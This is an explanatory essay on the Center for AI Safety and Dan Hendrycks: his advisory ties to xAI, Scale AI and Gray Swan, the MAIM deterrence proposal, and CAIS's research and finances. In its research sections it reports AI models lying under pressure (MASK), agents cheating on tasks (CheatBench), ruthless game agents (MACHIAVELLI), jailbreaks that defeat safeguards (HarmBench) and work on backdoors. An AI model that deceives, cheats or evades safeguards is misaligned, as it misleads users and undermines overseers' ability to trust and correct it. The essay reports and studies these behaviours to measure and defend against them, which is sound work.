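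Signing it didn't commit CAIS to the view of Alexander's opponents, because one can distrust Anthropic and still think a unilateral halt would be useless. But signing did count against the hope of a trustworthy leader, which Hendrycks and Mazeika had already doubted in 2022.

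## What are Dan Hendrycks's ties to xAI, Scale AI and Gray Swan?

On 18 November 2026, the day CAIS signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, Hendrycks spoke on a panel at the DealBook Summit, a *New York Times* conference. According to Constantin's *DealBook AGI panel* (2026), the moderator, Michael Barbaro, said that Hendrycks had been a safety adviser to several AI companies until hours earlier. Barbaro was almost certainly referring to Hendrycks's two best-known roles, at xAI and Scale AI. Hendrycks had advised xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, for more than three years. It is less clear whether Barbaro also meant Gray Swan, an AI security company in which Hendrycks once held shares.

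### xAI

In 2021, as a doctoral student, Hendrycks predicted on an online forum that Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI and later left it, would return to building advanced AI in 2023. According to Time, when reports of Musk's new company appeared in the spring of 2023, CAIS's newsletter, which Hendrycks edits, warned that the company would probably increase competition between developers and leave them less time for safety. Hendrycks then emailed Igor Babuschkin, a senior employee there, to ask how it planned to approach safety. The exchange turned into a recruitment process, and Hendrycks did not meet Musk until late in it.

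xAI launched in July 2023, and its website named Hendrycks as an adviser from the start, as Fortune (2023) reported. He accepted a salary of $1 a year and no equity, to avoid conflicts of interest. The programme of a 2025 AI conference in Singapore, SCAI (2025), described him as holding the role "independently".

He did not withdraw the newsletter's warning. He told Time that competitive pressure was the largest risk factor and that he had raised it with Musk at their first meeting. He said Musk "agreed we should not try to win the extinction race". Hendrycks hoped governments would deal with the competition. Meanwhile, he expected xAI to become one of the leading companies because of Musk's wealth, and he preferred to be there making its systems as safe as possible.

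That argument is reasonable if xAI would have grown just as fast without him. This seems likely, since a part-time safety adviser doesn't raise billions of dollars or buy chips. But the argument doesn't show whether the company would listen to him.

### Scale AI

Hendrycks became an adviser to Scale AI in November 2024. Scale employs many people to label and write data that other companies use to train and test their models. According to Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk's xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, he joked that the job paid twelve times as much as xAI, "namely $12 a year instead of $1". He again took no equity.

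Hendrycks said that he and Scale had already worked together for a year on evaluating the safety and abilities of models. One product of this work was Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test for AI systems. CAIS gained a partner with the money and large workforce that a nonprofit needs to collect thousands of expert questions.

Goldman thought that Scale gained political connections as well as connections to researchers. Donald Trump had just won the presidential election with Musk's support, and Hendrycks was close to Musk. Scale already had a link to the new administration through its managing director, Michael Kratsios, who had been chief technology officer in Trump's first term. The political value of the appointment is Goldman's inference, but it shows why an adviser's token salary doesn't tell us how much the company benefits.

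In June 2025 Meta, one of the largest AI developers, bought 49% of Scale and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead Meta's work on superintelligence. Hendrycks was still advising Scale, unpaid, that October.

### Gray Swan

Hendrycks's stake in Gray Swan was the only one of these ties that could have made him rich. Gray Swan sells tools for finding and fixing weaknesses in AI models, such as when a chatbot can be tricked into giving dangerous instructions. The company launched publicly on 16 July 2024, while the California legislature was considering SB 1047.

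Three days later Pirate Wires (2024), a technology and politics publication generally hostile to AI regulation, accused him of a possible conflict of interest. It described him as a co-founder of Gray Swan and argued that the company seemed well placed to supply the auditing data the bill would require. It also quoted the Action Fund's senior policy counsel as saying that CAIS set up the Action Fund partly because Senator Wiener had contacted it.

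Gray Swan (2024) responded on 25 July that it took no position on SB 1047, was not and would not become a compliance auditor, and did not depend on the bill for its business. It said Hendrycks would give up his entire stake to avoid "even the appearance of a financial conflict" and would stay on as an unpaid adviser.

The company called Hendrycks an adviser, Pirate Wires called him a co-founder, and Goldman called him an investor. These descriptions are compatible, since somebody can help start a company and hold shares in it without working there full time. Scott Alexander, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, valued the stake at about $20 million, which suggests that Hendrycks was more than an occasional consultant. That figure was presumably an estimate for shares in a very young private company, and he could not necessarily have sold them for that much.

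A law that made developers test their models more thoroughly would probably have increased demand for Gray Swan's products, whether or not the company ever carried out a formal audit. Hendrycks had a financial interest in the bill while the Action Fund was promoting it, and he gave up his shares only after a public complaint. But he had been arguing for stricter safety rules since 2021, and he gave up the shares rather than stop supporting the bill. His lobbying after July 2024 is certainly hard to explain by greed. Alexander wrote that the episode had given him a reputation for being incorruptible.

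### What the advice consisted of

In October 2025 Hendrycks told the Observer that much of his work for xAI and Scale AI concerned dangers such as bioweapons and cyberattacks. The company sets a threshold for how dangerous a model may be, tests whether the model stays below it, and then tries to lower the threshold over time.

xAI's risk management framework, published in August 2025, gives examples of such thresholds. A model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in a test, such as requests for help making a biological weapon. To assess the risk of people losing control of a model, xAI relied partly on MASK, an honesty test that CAIS and Scale had built together. MASK asks a model a neutral question to establish what it believes, then pressures it to say something else, for example by telling it to speak for a company with something to hide. xAI's limit was a dishonesty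 rate below one in two.

So a model could lie in 49% of these cases and still be acceptable. The test is designed to tempt models into lying, so they would lie less often in ordinary conversation, and Hendrycks said that thresholds should become stricter. But the limit is very generous. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, called the framework dreadful.

Hendrycks also helped both companies measure political bias. He was interested in what he called "covert activism", where a model says nothing false but selects facts that make one side look better. A test can detect when a chatbot only praises one politician and only criticizes her opponent, and developers can then train the model to reduce the imbalance. This work has little to do with extinction, though a hidden political slant is a small example of a model pursuing a goal its users can't see. The work also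 suited Musk, who promotes xAI's chatbot, Grok, as less "woke" than its rivals. In July 2025 users noticed that Grok 4, then the newest version, sometimes looked up Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions.

The third part of the work was how xAI releases updates. Earlier that month, Grok had praised Hitler and made other antisemitic remarks on X, xAI's social network. The company apologised and blamed a change to Grok's instructions. Hendrycks told the Observer that xAI had since added more checks and delays before releasing updates, which he called "a very positive development in view of the event".

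He may well be right that the process improved. However, xAI had also promised stricter checks in May 2025, after Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Less than two months later, Grok praised Hitler.

### xAI's safety record

Outside reviewers have been much less impressed with xAI than Hendrycks was. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, asks a panel of experts to grade the leading AI companies on safety. xAI got a D in July 2025 and again that December. The grading was harsh, with no company scoring above a C+, but Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all did better than xAI. The institute has no obvious reason to be unfair to Musk, who gave it $10 million early on.

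The problem was clearest in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a report on how it had tested the model for dangerous abilities. Companies usually publish such a report with a new model, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for not doing so. Hendrycks replied on X that xAI had run such tests. The company published a report about six weeks later.

His answer was probably true and useful to know, but readers couldn't see the results and had to take his word for it until the report appeared. In his own research, by contrast, he had always published his tests so that anyone could run them and check the scores.

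In January 2026, after xAI introduced the checks that Hendrycks welcomed, Grok was producing sexualised images of real women and of children when users asked for them. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Common Sense Media, an American organisation that reviews technology for families, rated Grok among the worst chatbots it had assessed for children's safety. Tests for bioweapons would not have caught these harms, which are the kind the AI ethics camp complains about, but ordinary caution before release might have.

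In November 2026, four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which had by then absorbed xAI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The groups alleged that the companies do not understand their AI systems or know how to control them. This is an unproven allegation against the whole industry, so it doesn't help rank xAI against its rivals.

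### Superintelligence Strategy

Hendrycks told Time in 2023 that companies were "potentially a bit of a distraction". He expected armed forces to realise how useful powerful AI would be, and thought a resulting international arms race would have an 80% chance of ending in a catastrophe that could kill most or all of humanity. His most ambitious response was *Superintelligence Strategy*, published on 5 March 2025, which the Center for AI Safety lists among its conceptual research.

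He wrote it with Wang, whose company he was advising, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Hendrycks had been a fellow since 2023 of AI2050, a programme of Schmidt's philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, that supported his technical research, according to the organisation's *Community Perspective*.

Their argument starts from the possibility that AI systems will take over AI research. If thousands of artificial researchers worked day and night on their own successors, a country might make a decade's progress in a year and reach superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at almost every intellectual task. If the United States were about to do this, China would be at its mercy if the Americans kept control of the AI, and in danger along with everyone else if they lost it. China would therefore have a strong reason to stop the project before it finished, and the United States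 would have the same reason if China were ahead.

*Superintelligence Strategy* argued that it should be fairly easy to stop a rival from building superintelligence, because the most powerful AI requires enormous data centres that use a great deal of electricity and are hard to hide. A government could begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, then openly launch cyberattacks on power supplies and cooling systems. As a last resort, it could bomb the buildings. Each government knows this, so each should hesitate to race for superintelligence. The paper called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War standoff in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. It claimed that MAIM already described the relationship between the United States and China.

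They therefore opposed a secret government crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. A commission advising Congress had recommended a similar programme in November 2024. They argued that it would alarm China and invite sabotage. To make the balance more stable, they also suggested building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and letting countries inspect each other's projects.

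Two other policies accompanied the threat of sabotage. The first was to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists by tracking advanced chips and protecting models from theft. The second was to compete in ways that do not require a race to superintelligence, mainly by manufacturing chips in America, because most of the best ones come from Taiwan, which China might invade.

The weakest part of the proposal is the comparison with nuclear weapons. Under MAD, each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, and a missile launch is easy to see, whereas MAIM requires a country to strike a research project while there is still time to stop it. An important advance may be a better algorithm, which would not show up in satellite photographs. A nervous government could attack a harmless project, or wait for proof until it is too late. MIRI, which shares CAIS's fear of extinction, argued in 2025 that the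 plan needed changes before it would meet the conditions for deterrence.

A government may also doubt the threat. Bombing a data centre in China or the United States would be an act of war against a nuclear power, and a president might prefer an uncertain danger from AI to a certain one from missiles. Threats of quieter sabotage are easier to believe, but the sabotage may only cause a delay. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed about a thousand centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme around 2010, and Iran replaced them and carried on. Repeated attacks might also persuade a country to bury its data centres, spread them out and work faster.

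Later in 2025 Hendrycks and Adam Khoja, a frequent co-author, replied to the critics that deterrence was still the best option available. The argument has some merit. A treaty to halt the most dangerous projects would face the same difficulty in monitoring rivals, and countries are more likely to sign one if they expect racing ahead alone to fail. Deterrence also doesn't need certainty, since a government that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of losing a hundred-billion-dollar project may prefer to negotiate. The reply is weaker on false alarms, because any realistic threat would involve enough uncertainty to cause a war by mistake.

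ChinaTalk, a podcast about China and technology, asked Hendrycks whether the two countries could hope for any stable state on the way to human-level AI. By November 2026 he wanted to stop progress toward it. At the DealBook Summit he called for an indefinite pause in the largest training runs, with exceptions for narrow systems such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. Under his proposal, companies could keep selling their existing models and spend the pause making them more reliable, fixing security holes and repairing vulnerable infrastructure. Max Hodak, a co-founder of the brain-implant company Neuralink, objected on the same panel that enforcing a ban would take "an exhaustive surveillance state".

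Wang's part in the paper makes its call for restraint look odd. In January 2025 he had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling President Trump that America must win the AI war. In the week the paper came out, Scale announced a contract to build AI for American military planners, and three months later Wang left to build superintelligence at Meta. The paper favoured military AI and opposed only a rush for dominance, so none of this refutes it, but his part in it evidently did not commit him to staying out of the AI race.

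### Influence or cover

Hendrycks benefited from these roles. He says he spent a lot of time with Musk, and he learned about tests that xAI had not published. xAI used a CAIS benchmark in its safety rules. Musk also endorsed SB 1047, though he might have done so even if Hendrycks had not been an adviser.

xAI got something too. In July 2023 the company was new, and it had no safety record. It did have the name of the man who had organised the Statement two months earlier. A VentureBeat headline called Hendrycks a "doomer advisor" and xAI the fourth top laboratory focused on an AI apocalypse. Few reporters would have described it that way because of anything the company had built.

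An adviser's influence on a company depends partly on his powers, and Hendrycks could not block a release. Paul Christiano, another signatory of the Statement, took a position with more power in September 2026, when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit arm and its Safety and Security Committee. He also did more than Hendrycks to limit how much his role shielded the company from criticism. According to Raj, in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano said a day after joining that his presence was not an endorsement, that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and that people should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results".

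By that standard xAI looks poor, because its failures are public and the checks Hendrycks praised are hard for outsiders to verify. xAI could have been worse without him, though nobody can show this. In 2026 he concluded that companies had spent years blocking the narrow technical rules he used to favour, so he now wanted "a more blunt intervention". He was speaking of the industry, not xAI in particular, but three years of advising the company from inside had evidently not convinced him that persuasion would be enough.

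CAIS has itself argued against such ties in general. After Anthropic's stock market launch, its newsletter argued that AI safety groups rarely criticise Anthropic because they fear losing funding or jobs. It called Anthropic's leadership "roughly" the sole funder of the field. That was not true of CAIS in 2023, when VentureBeat reported that over 90% of CAIS's money came from Open Philanthropy, but the pressure the newsletter described is real.

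Hendrycks's $1 salary protected him from financial pressure to go easy on xAI, but loyalty and the wish to keep his access can also soften a person's criticism. In public he was noticeably kinder to xAI than to Anthropic. He told the Observer that Musk was enjoyable to work with and independent enough not to have to flatter investors.

CAIS has since said in its newsletter that it led *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Hendrycks stopped advising Anthropic's competitors only on the day the statement came out, and CAIS can't have gathered a coalition of Nobel laureates and Turing Award winners in a few hours. So he was advising a rival while CAIS prepared to attack Anthropic on the eve of a share sale that raised more than $81 billion.

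There are good reasons to doubt that Hendrycks criticized Anthropic to help Musk. He had no shares in xAI that could rise if Anthropic's fell. *The MisAnthropic Statement* singles out Anthropic for presenting itself as a safety company, which xAI did much less, and its introduction says that Anthropic's rivals are racing too. Babuschkin, whom Hendrycks had emailed in 2023 and who has since left xAI, signed the statement. Most importantly, in 2022, before xAI existed, Hendrycks and Mazeika had rejected the idea that a well-meaning company should race ahead of its rivals. The campaign follows more naturally from that view than from any wish to help Musk. Even so, Hendrycks would have been in a stronger position to criticize Anthropic if he had resigned before CAIS began collecting signatures.

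## Did CAIS stop doing ML safety research?

CAIS did not stop doing ML safety research. Its researchers published more technical papers in each year from 2023 to 2025 than in 2022, when CAIS opened, even while the Action Fund lobbied and Hendrycks advised companies. The Action Fund paid for its lobbying with donations it raised itself. But the subjects of the research changed. Hendrycks used to test whether classifiers could recognize objects in foggy images, and by 2024 he and his colleagues were mostly working on how to keep people from using language models to do serious harm.

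### Counting the papers

The Center for AI Safety keeps a dated list of its research on its website and labels most of the entries. The table below follows those labels. Papers labeled "Conceptual Research" count as conceptual, which includes philosophy, strategy and policy. Papers labeled "Capability Benchmark" count as measurements of what AI can do. All other technical papers count as safety research.

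| Year | Technical safety | Measurement of capability | Conceptual and policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 2023 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 2024 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2025 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| 2026, to late November | 3 | 0 | 2 |

CAIS dates *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* to June 2023, but Hendrycks and Mazeika published it a year earlier, so the table includes it under 2022. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025), which measures how well a model solves practical problems in a virus laboratory, is the hardest paper to classify. It tests ability, but CAIS labels it "Biosecurity". Moving it would split the 2025 technical papers four and four.

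CAIS published as many technical papers in 2024, when the Action Fund was fighting for SB 1047, as it did in 2023, which suggests that advocacy did not push out technical research. Its conceptual work, the kind of writing closest to advocacy, disappeared that year.

The list is incomplete. It omits DecodingTrust, a prize-winning study of GPT-4's weaknesses that CAIS counted among its own research in its review of 2023. It also omits MMLU and MATH, Hendrycks's two best-known tests of knowledge and reasoning, although it includes ImageNet-C and other papers he wrote before CAIS existed. Perhaps CAIS doesn't regard MMLU and MATH as safety research. If so, the three capability tests of 2025 reflect a real change of policy.

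The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort. Hendrycks wrote one of the 2026 papers alone, while more than a thousand people contributed to Humanity's Last Exam.

### From damaged photographs to dangerous requests

CAIS gives the label "Robustness" to eight of the eleven technical papers it lists from 2019 to 2021, and to seven of the twelve from 2023 and 2024. By then the label's meaning had largely changed. Two papers from October 2023 are the last on the list about attacks on image classifiers. The others from those two years are about whether language models will follow their rules when users try hard to make them break them. Only one paper since the start of 2025 has had the label.

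CAIS researchers also showed in 2023 that people could get past the safeguards on all the leading chatbots. Much of their work the next year was an attempt to measure and fix the problem.

HarmBench, from February 2024, measures how well models and defences resist attempts to elicit harmful behaviour. Companies had been testing their models against different harmful requests and scoring the answers differently, so nobody could compare the results. Mazeika and his co-authors wrote 510 examples of harmful behaviour, set one method for judging whether a model had complied, and ran 18 methods of attack against 33 models and defences. None of the attacks worked every time, and no defence stopped them all. Larger models were no safer than smaller ones, which suggests that this weakness persists as models improve. The Center for AI Safety (2024) reported that the American and British AI Safety Institutes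 used HarmBench when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release.

CAIS based its fix on representation engineering, a method that Andy Zou and colleagues published in October 2023. A language model turns text into long lists of numbers as it works. Zou and his colleagues gave a model pairs of instructions that differed in one respect, such as to answer honestly or dishonestly, and recorded the numbers each time. The consistent difference between the two recordings gave them a direction inside the model that corresponded to honesty. They could then measure how strongly the model's numbers pointed in that direction. They could also add the direction while the model ran to make it more honest, or subtract it to make it lie. This is fairly close to the lie detector that Hendrycks and Woodside had hoped for in 2022.

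The Center for AI Safety (2023) called "Representation Engineering", by Andy Zou and colleagues, the first paper to control whether a model lies by changing its internals. That is generous, since Kenneth Li and colleagues had used a similar technique to make a model more truthful a few months earlier. But "Representation Engineering" applied the idea much more widely, to power-seeking and ethical behaviour as well as honesty.

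Circuit breakers, from 2024, apply the same idea to defence. Developers normally train a model to recognise and refuse bad requests, and attackers look for wordings it doesn't recognise. Zou and colleagues focused on the answer instead. They retrained the model so that when its internal numbers start to resemble those behind a harmful answer, they shift away and the answer breaks down. They also kept the numbers for harmless requests unchanged, so that the model stayed useful. In a competition with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes, people needed about 20,000 attempts to defeat a model with this protection. That is a strong result, though a single success would be enough for a terrorist.

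Other researchers at CAIS tried to remove the dangerous knowledge from models altogether. The WMDP benchmark, named after weapons of mass destruction, contains 3,668 multiple-choice questions (4,157 in the first version) on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. The questions are a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, since publishing the hazardous knowledge itself would defeat the purpose. The researchers also published an "unlearning" method that lowered a model's score on these questions while leaving its general language ability roughly intact. A third project tried to make such safeguards keep working after somebody downloads an open model and trains it further.

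Five of the six technical papers from 2024 are about this sort of misuse, which the Action Fund was by then trying to address through legislation. WMDP appeared a month after Senator Wiener introduced SB 1047, and its three subjects are all among the harms named in the bill. A company that had to assess its model under the bill would have needed tests of roughly this kind.

### Lying, cheating and the pursuit of power

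A smaller group of papers concerns AI systems that misbehave on their own. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, from April 2023, uses 134 text adventure games in which the player reads scenes, chooses actions and earns points for reaching goals. Alexander Pan and his co-authors had a language model label what the choices involved in more than half a million scenes, then used the labels to calculate 13 measures covering deception, rule-breaking, the pursuit of power and harm to other characters.

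Researchers found that AI agents trained only to earn points in adventure games became more ruthless than agents that chose at random. Instructing the agents to be ethical or penalising harmful choices made them behave better, but the better-behaved agents usually earned fewer points. Because fictional adventures often reward villainy, we can infer little from the size of this trade-off about an AI system in an office. The trade-off is still relevant to Hendrycks's argument from natural selection, which depends on ethical behaviour being a disadvantage.

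MASK, the honesty test that xAI used in its safety rules, came out in March 2025 on the same day as *Superintelligence Strategy*. MASK found that larger models are more accurate but no more honest. A model can score well on a truthfulness test because it has the facts right, and still say something it believes is false when a user pressures it.

CheatBench (September 2026) gives AI agents difficult assignments in ten categories, including mathematics, coding and office work, along with an opportunity to cheat, such as a hidden answer or another agent's finished work. The researchers then review what the agent did. According to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the least likely to cheat, at 11%, followed by Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 at 39%, Gemini and DeepSeek at 75% each, and xAI's Grok at 78%.

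These results were awkward for Hendrycks because he was still an adviser to xAI and because CAIS signed *The MisAnthropic Statement* less than two months later. They are good evidence that his ties did not shape the research, since a laboratory that wanted to flatter xAI and embarrass Anthropic would probably not have published them. They also don't contradict the statement, because a company whose model seldom cheats can still race towards self-improving AI.

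### Humanity's Last Exam

By 2024 the best models scored so close to the top of MMLU that the test was no longer useful for comparing them. CAIS and Scale AI asked experts around the world for harder questions for a new test, and offered $500,000 in prizes. They discarded questions that the leading models could answer and had other experts review the rest. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The final version has 2,500 questions on more than a hundred subjects.

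When CAIS released the exam in January 2025, GPT-4o scored about 3% and the best models scored below 10%. The models were usually confident in their wrong answers. The organisers had removed questions that models could answer, so low scores at the start were guaranteed, and the rise since then is more informative. In November 2025 Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without outside tools, and later models have scored higher.

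FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI for scientists, estimated in July 2025 that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions. Questions that every model gets wrong are more likely than others to have wrong official answers, so selecting for them may have brought in errors as well as hard problems. A score near 100% would be suspicious, because the model would have to match any wrong answers too.

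The two other capability tests of 2025 were EnigmaEval, a collection of long puzzles, and the Remote Labor Index, which Scale also helped to build. For the index, researchers collected real freelance projects of the sort advertised on Upwork and asked human judges whether an AI system's work would satisfy the client. In late 2025, the best system succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. About a year later, IT Brew reported, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic succeeded on around a fifth.

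The Center for AI Safety has a rule against research that makes models safer only by making them more capable in general. The tests don't break this rule, because they measure capabilities rather than improve them. But the earlier worry about MMLU applies to them too, since companies soon began advertising their scores on Humanity's Last Exam. The earlier defence, that people need to know what AI can do, fits the Remote Labor Index best. Companies can't easily train for a whole labour market, and how quickly AI learns to do people's jobs matters to anyone who fears, as Hendrycks does, that competition will force firms to hand over control to AI.

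### The Safetywashing study

In July 2024 Richard Ren, Steven Basart, Hendrycks and nine others published *Safetywashing*, a study of whether tests of AI safety measure safety. It applies the idea of capabilities externalities to the field's benchmarks in general. Hendrycks and Mazeika had illustrated the idea with one example in 2022.

They began by giving each of several dozen models a score for general ability. They ran the models on standard tests, including MMLU, and used principal component analysis, which finds the single weighted average of the tests that captures as much as possible of the difference between models. Then they compared this score with each model's result on a safety benchmark, using Spearman's rank correlation. For n models the formula is

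ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where d is the gap between a model's place in the ability ranking and its place in the safety ranking. A value of 1 means that the rankings are identical, 0 means that they are unrelated, and −1 means that one is the reverse of the other.

Five imaginary models, A to E, are ordered from most to least capable. If a safety test ranks them A, B, C, E, D, only D and E have moved, by one place each, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9. Anyone who knew the models' general ability could have guessed this result. If another test ranks them C, E, A, D, B, Σd² is 26 and ρ is −0.3, so that test is measuring something that general ability does not explain.

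Many of the safety benchmarks closely tracked general ability, like the ranking with ρ at 0.9, and their scores also rose with the amount of computing used in training. This makes "safetywashing" possible, where a company trains a bigger model and presents its higher safety scores as progress on safety. Results on ETHICS, Hendrycks's own 2020 collection of moral scenarios, followed general ability closely. Resistance to attacks of the kind in HarmBench did not, and more capable models did worse on WMDP because they knew more about dangerous things.

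The 2024 study's criticism applies to the older robustness research but does not invalidate it. Better image classifiers generally make fewer mistakes on damaged photographs too, so some of the progress on such tests since 2019 would have come without any work on robustness. Hendrycks and Dietterich saw this problem in 2019, and their separate score for the extra errors that damage causes was an early attempt to distinguish robustness gains from general improvement, as the 2024 study recommends.

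Whether a high correlation matters depends on one's goal. A driver is safer in a car that sees better in fog, whether the improvement came from a robustness researcher or a larger network. The study matters most to people who have limited money for safety and want to spend it on problems the industry won't fix as a side effect of other work. Its correlations also describe the models that existed in 2024. Measures that rose together in those models could diverge in later ones, which is roughly what people who worry about deceptive AI expect. A test that looks redundant today may therefore still be worth keeping.

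The study seems to have guided CAIS's later work. MASK deliberately measures a model's honesty separately from its knowledge, whereas most earlier tests of truthfulness had mixed the two.

### Helping other people's research

CAIS also funds other people's ML safety research. It opened its compute cluster in February 2023, and by that November about 200 researchers had used it for 63 projects and 32 papers. In a survey of laboratories using the cluster, 70% of respondents told CAIS that their project would have been impossible at its current scale without it. The rest said it had sped up their work considerably. These answers are believable given the cost of renting similar computing power, though people tend to speak well of valuable things they get for free.

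According to Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile that reproduces parts of CAIS's tax filings, the cluster had 256 A100 chips in 2023 and cost $2.8 million that year. By the end of 2024, around 350 researchers had used it, and the total had reached 109 papers, 77 of them from that year. Measured by papers, support for outside researchers more than doubled in the year of SB 1047.

Many of these papers have little to do with catastrophe. One reported the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned the name of a celebrity's mother from its training data often fails to name the celebrity when asked who the mother's child is. Several others concern backdoors, a topic from the 2021 agenda. CAIS also helped run a competition for detecting backdoors, which grew from 70 teams in 2022 to more than 125 in 2023.

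In 2024 CAIS offered $250,000 in prizes, funded by Schmidt Sciences, for new safety benchmarks in four categories: robustness, monitoring, alignment and safety applications. These are almost exactly the headings of the 2021 agenda by Hendrycks and colleagues. CAIS was still asking academics for the same kinds of work while it was also talking to legislators.

The cluster has probably shrunk since 2023. CAIS's web page for it now lists 80 A100 chips, less than a third of the 2023 number, and about 100 researchers. The researcher count is also below the 2023 total, possibly because it includes only current users. The drop in chips is harder to attribute to a change in counting, and it is the clearest sign of any cut in CAIS's support for ML safety.

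### Money and staff

American nonprofits must file a public yearly tax return, Form 990. The returns of CAIS and the Action Fund show how much each spent.

| Year | CAIS | Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $0.8 million | not yet founded |
| 2023 | at least $4.0 million | $0.1 million |
| 2024 | $7.2 million | $2.4 million |

The 2023 figure for CAIS is $2.8 million for the cluster plus $1.2 million for other field-building, and leaves out everything else it did that year. The 2024 figure is rounded and comes from Impala.

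CAIS was well funded from the start. Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety*, an entry in a nonprofit database, lists 2022 revenue of $6,660,060, spending of $816,760 and five employees. CAIS's largest listed grants, of $5.2 million and $4.0 million, came from Good Ventures, the foundation through which Dustin Moskovitz gives away much of his money. By 2024 its revenue had risen to $10.2 million, and no single funder supplied half of it. Two of the main contributors were the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and the National Philanthropic Trust, which mostly pass on gifts from individuals, so the filings don't identify the original donors.

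The Action Fund began small. In 2023 it took in $718,870 and spent $139,139, with two employees, according to Cause IQ's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund*. In 2024, the year of SB 1047, it took in $3,577,153 and spent $2,394,762, about 17 times its 2023 spending, according to its tax return on Siviq, which republishes tax data. It had only four employees that year. Hendrycks was its unpaid president and worked for it about five hours a week.

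Most of the Action Fund's spending went to outside firms: $501,237 to lobbyists, $476,914 to lawyers and $765,098 for other services. These payments don't include the salaries of its own staff, who also lobbied, and the return doesn't separate lobbying in Sacramento from lobbying in Washington. The Action Fund's total spending in 2024 was still less than CAIS had spent on the cluster alone in 2023.

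Comparing the two organisations understates advocacy somewhat, because CAIS was responsible for the Statement and also backed the later public campaigns. The returns also appear late. Varun Krovi signed the Action Fund's 2024 return in November 2025, so the accounts for 2026, CAIS's busiest year of campaigning, are unlikely to be public before late 2027.

### The change in 2026

The record up to the end of 2025 shows that CAIS added advocacy while continuing its ML safety research. The record for 2026 is less clear. CAIS published three technical papers in nearly eleven months of 2026, compared with eight in 2025, but two of the three had 13 or more authors, so many people were still doing technical work.

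Two of the three papers are also not closely related to either accidents or extinction. In one, the researchers measured what they call functional wellbeing, which means that a model consistently behaves as though some things are good for it and others bad. Abuse lowered it, and kindness and creative work raised it. The researchers did not claim that the models were conscious. In the other, they trained models to treat opposite political sides alike, a problem Hendrycks had also worked on for xAI and Scale AI. Only *CheatBench* deals with a danger that had been central to Hendrycks's warnings.

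In June 2026 CAIS appointed Devin Kim, an early xAI employee who had worked on training Grok, as president, with responsibility for research. Hendrycks remained executive director. CAIS also set up the Frontier Security Institute in Washington to advise the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress. *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026) describes the institute as a "translation layer" between AI developers and the people responsible for national security. Its director, Isaac Harris, is a former naval officer and Pentagon adviser on China, and its chief operating officer, Jeremy Pelter, has served as acting secretary of commerce. Some of its planned work is technical, including studying how to protect advanced models from theft and how military users should test them, but its leaders' backgrounds are typical of a policy institute.

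Mazeika, who has worked with Hendrycks since 2018, told IT Brew that recent incidents with rogue AI agents and the public discussion of catastrophe had made his work feel more urgent. He said they encouraged him to put off "longer-term scientific understanding" and look for practical measurements and fixes that would be ready sooner.

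## Do researchers treat ML safety and extinction-risk work as one field?

CAIS's list of its research includes both ImageNet-C, the test that used foggy photographs, and *CheatBench*, the test of whether AI agents cheat. Researchers outside CAIS disagree about whether work on making machines reliable and work on preventing extinction belong to one field. Philosophers have argued about what "AI safety" ought to mean, while other researchers have counted published papers by topic or studied the people who write them.

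### What the name ought to cover

Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer a broad definition, under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. A study of biased hiring software counts, and so does an attempt to stop a chatbot from helping a terrorist. Research on who may legitimately hold power over others, or on justice for people whom AI has already hurt, counts only if it also aims to reduce harm.

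They judge a definition by whether it explains what existing AI safety research has in common, and by whether adopting it would reduce harm. They think the narrow definition, which limits AI safety to catastrophes caused by future systems, fails both tests. Most technical research in the field consists of experiments on existing models, and a method for making a model robust has no special connection with catastrophe. Different harms also share causes. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making bombs because both reflect the text it learned from.

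Under the narrow definition, research on today's models counts only if its results will carry over to more powerful ones. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that two papers could describe similar experiments, yet only researchers who already worry about catastrophe would bother to argue that their results carry over. Membership in the field would then depend on researchers' opinions about the future. Hendrycks gave academics and effective altruists different main reasons for his work on honest AI, which shows how easily this could happen.

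One worry is that a broad definition would take attention away from catastrophes. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that every project would compete on how much harm it was likely to prevent, so research on catastrophes would keep its priority if it deserved it, though they suspect it doesn't. Their reply is fair but limited, because the two camps disagree mainly about how much harm each kind of research would prevent. A shared name would bring them into the same conferences and funding rounds, but it wouldn't settle how to divide the money.

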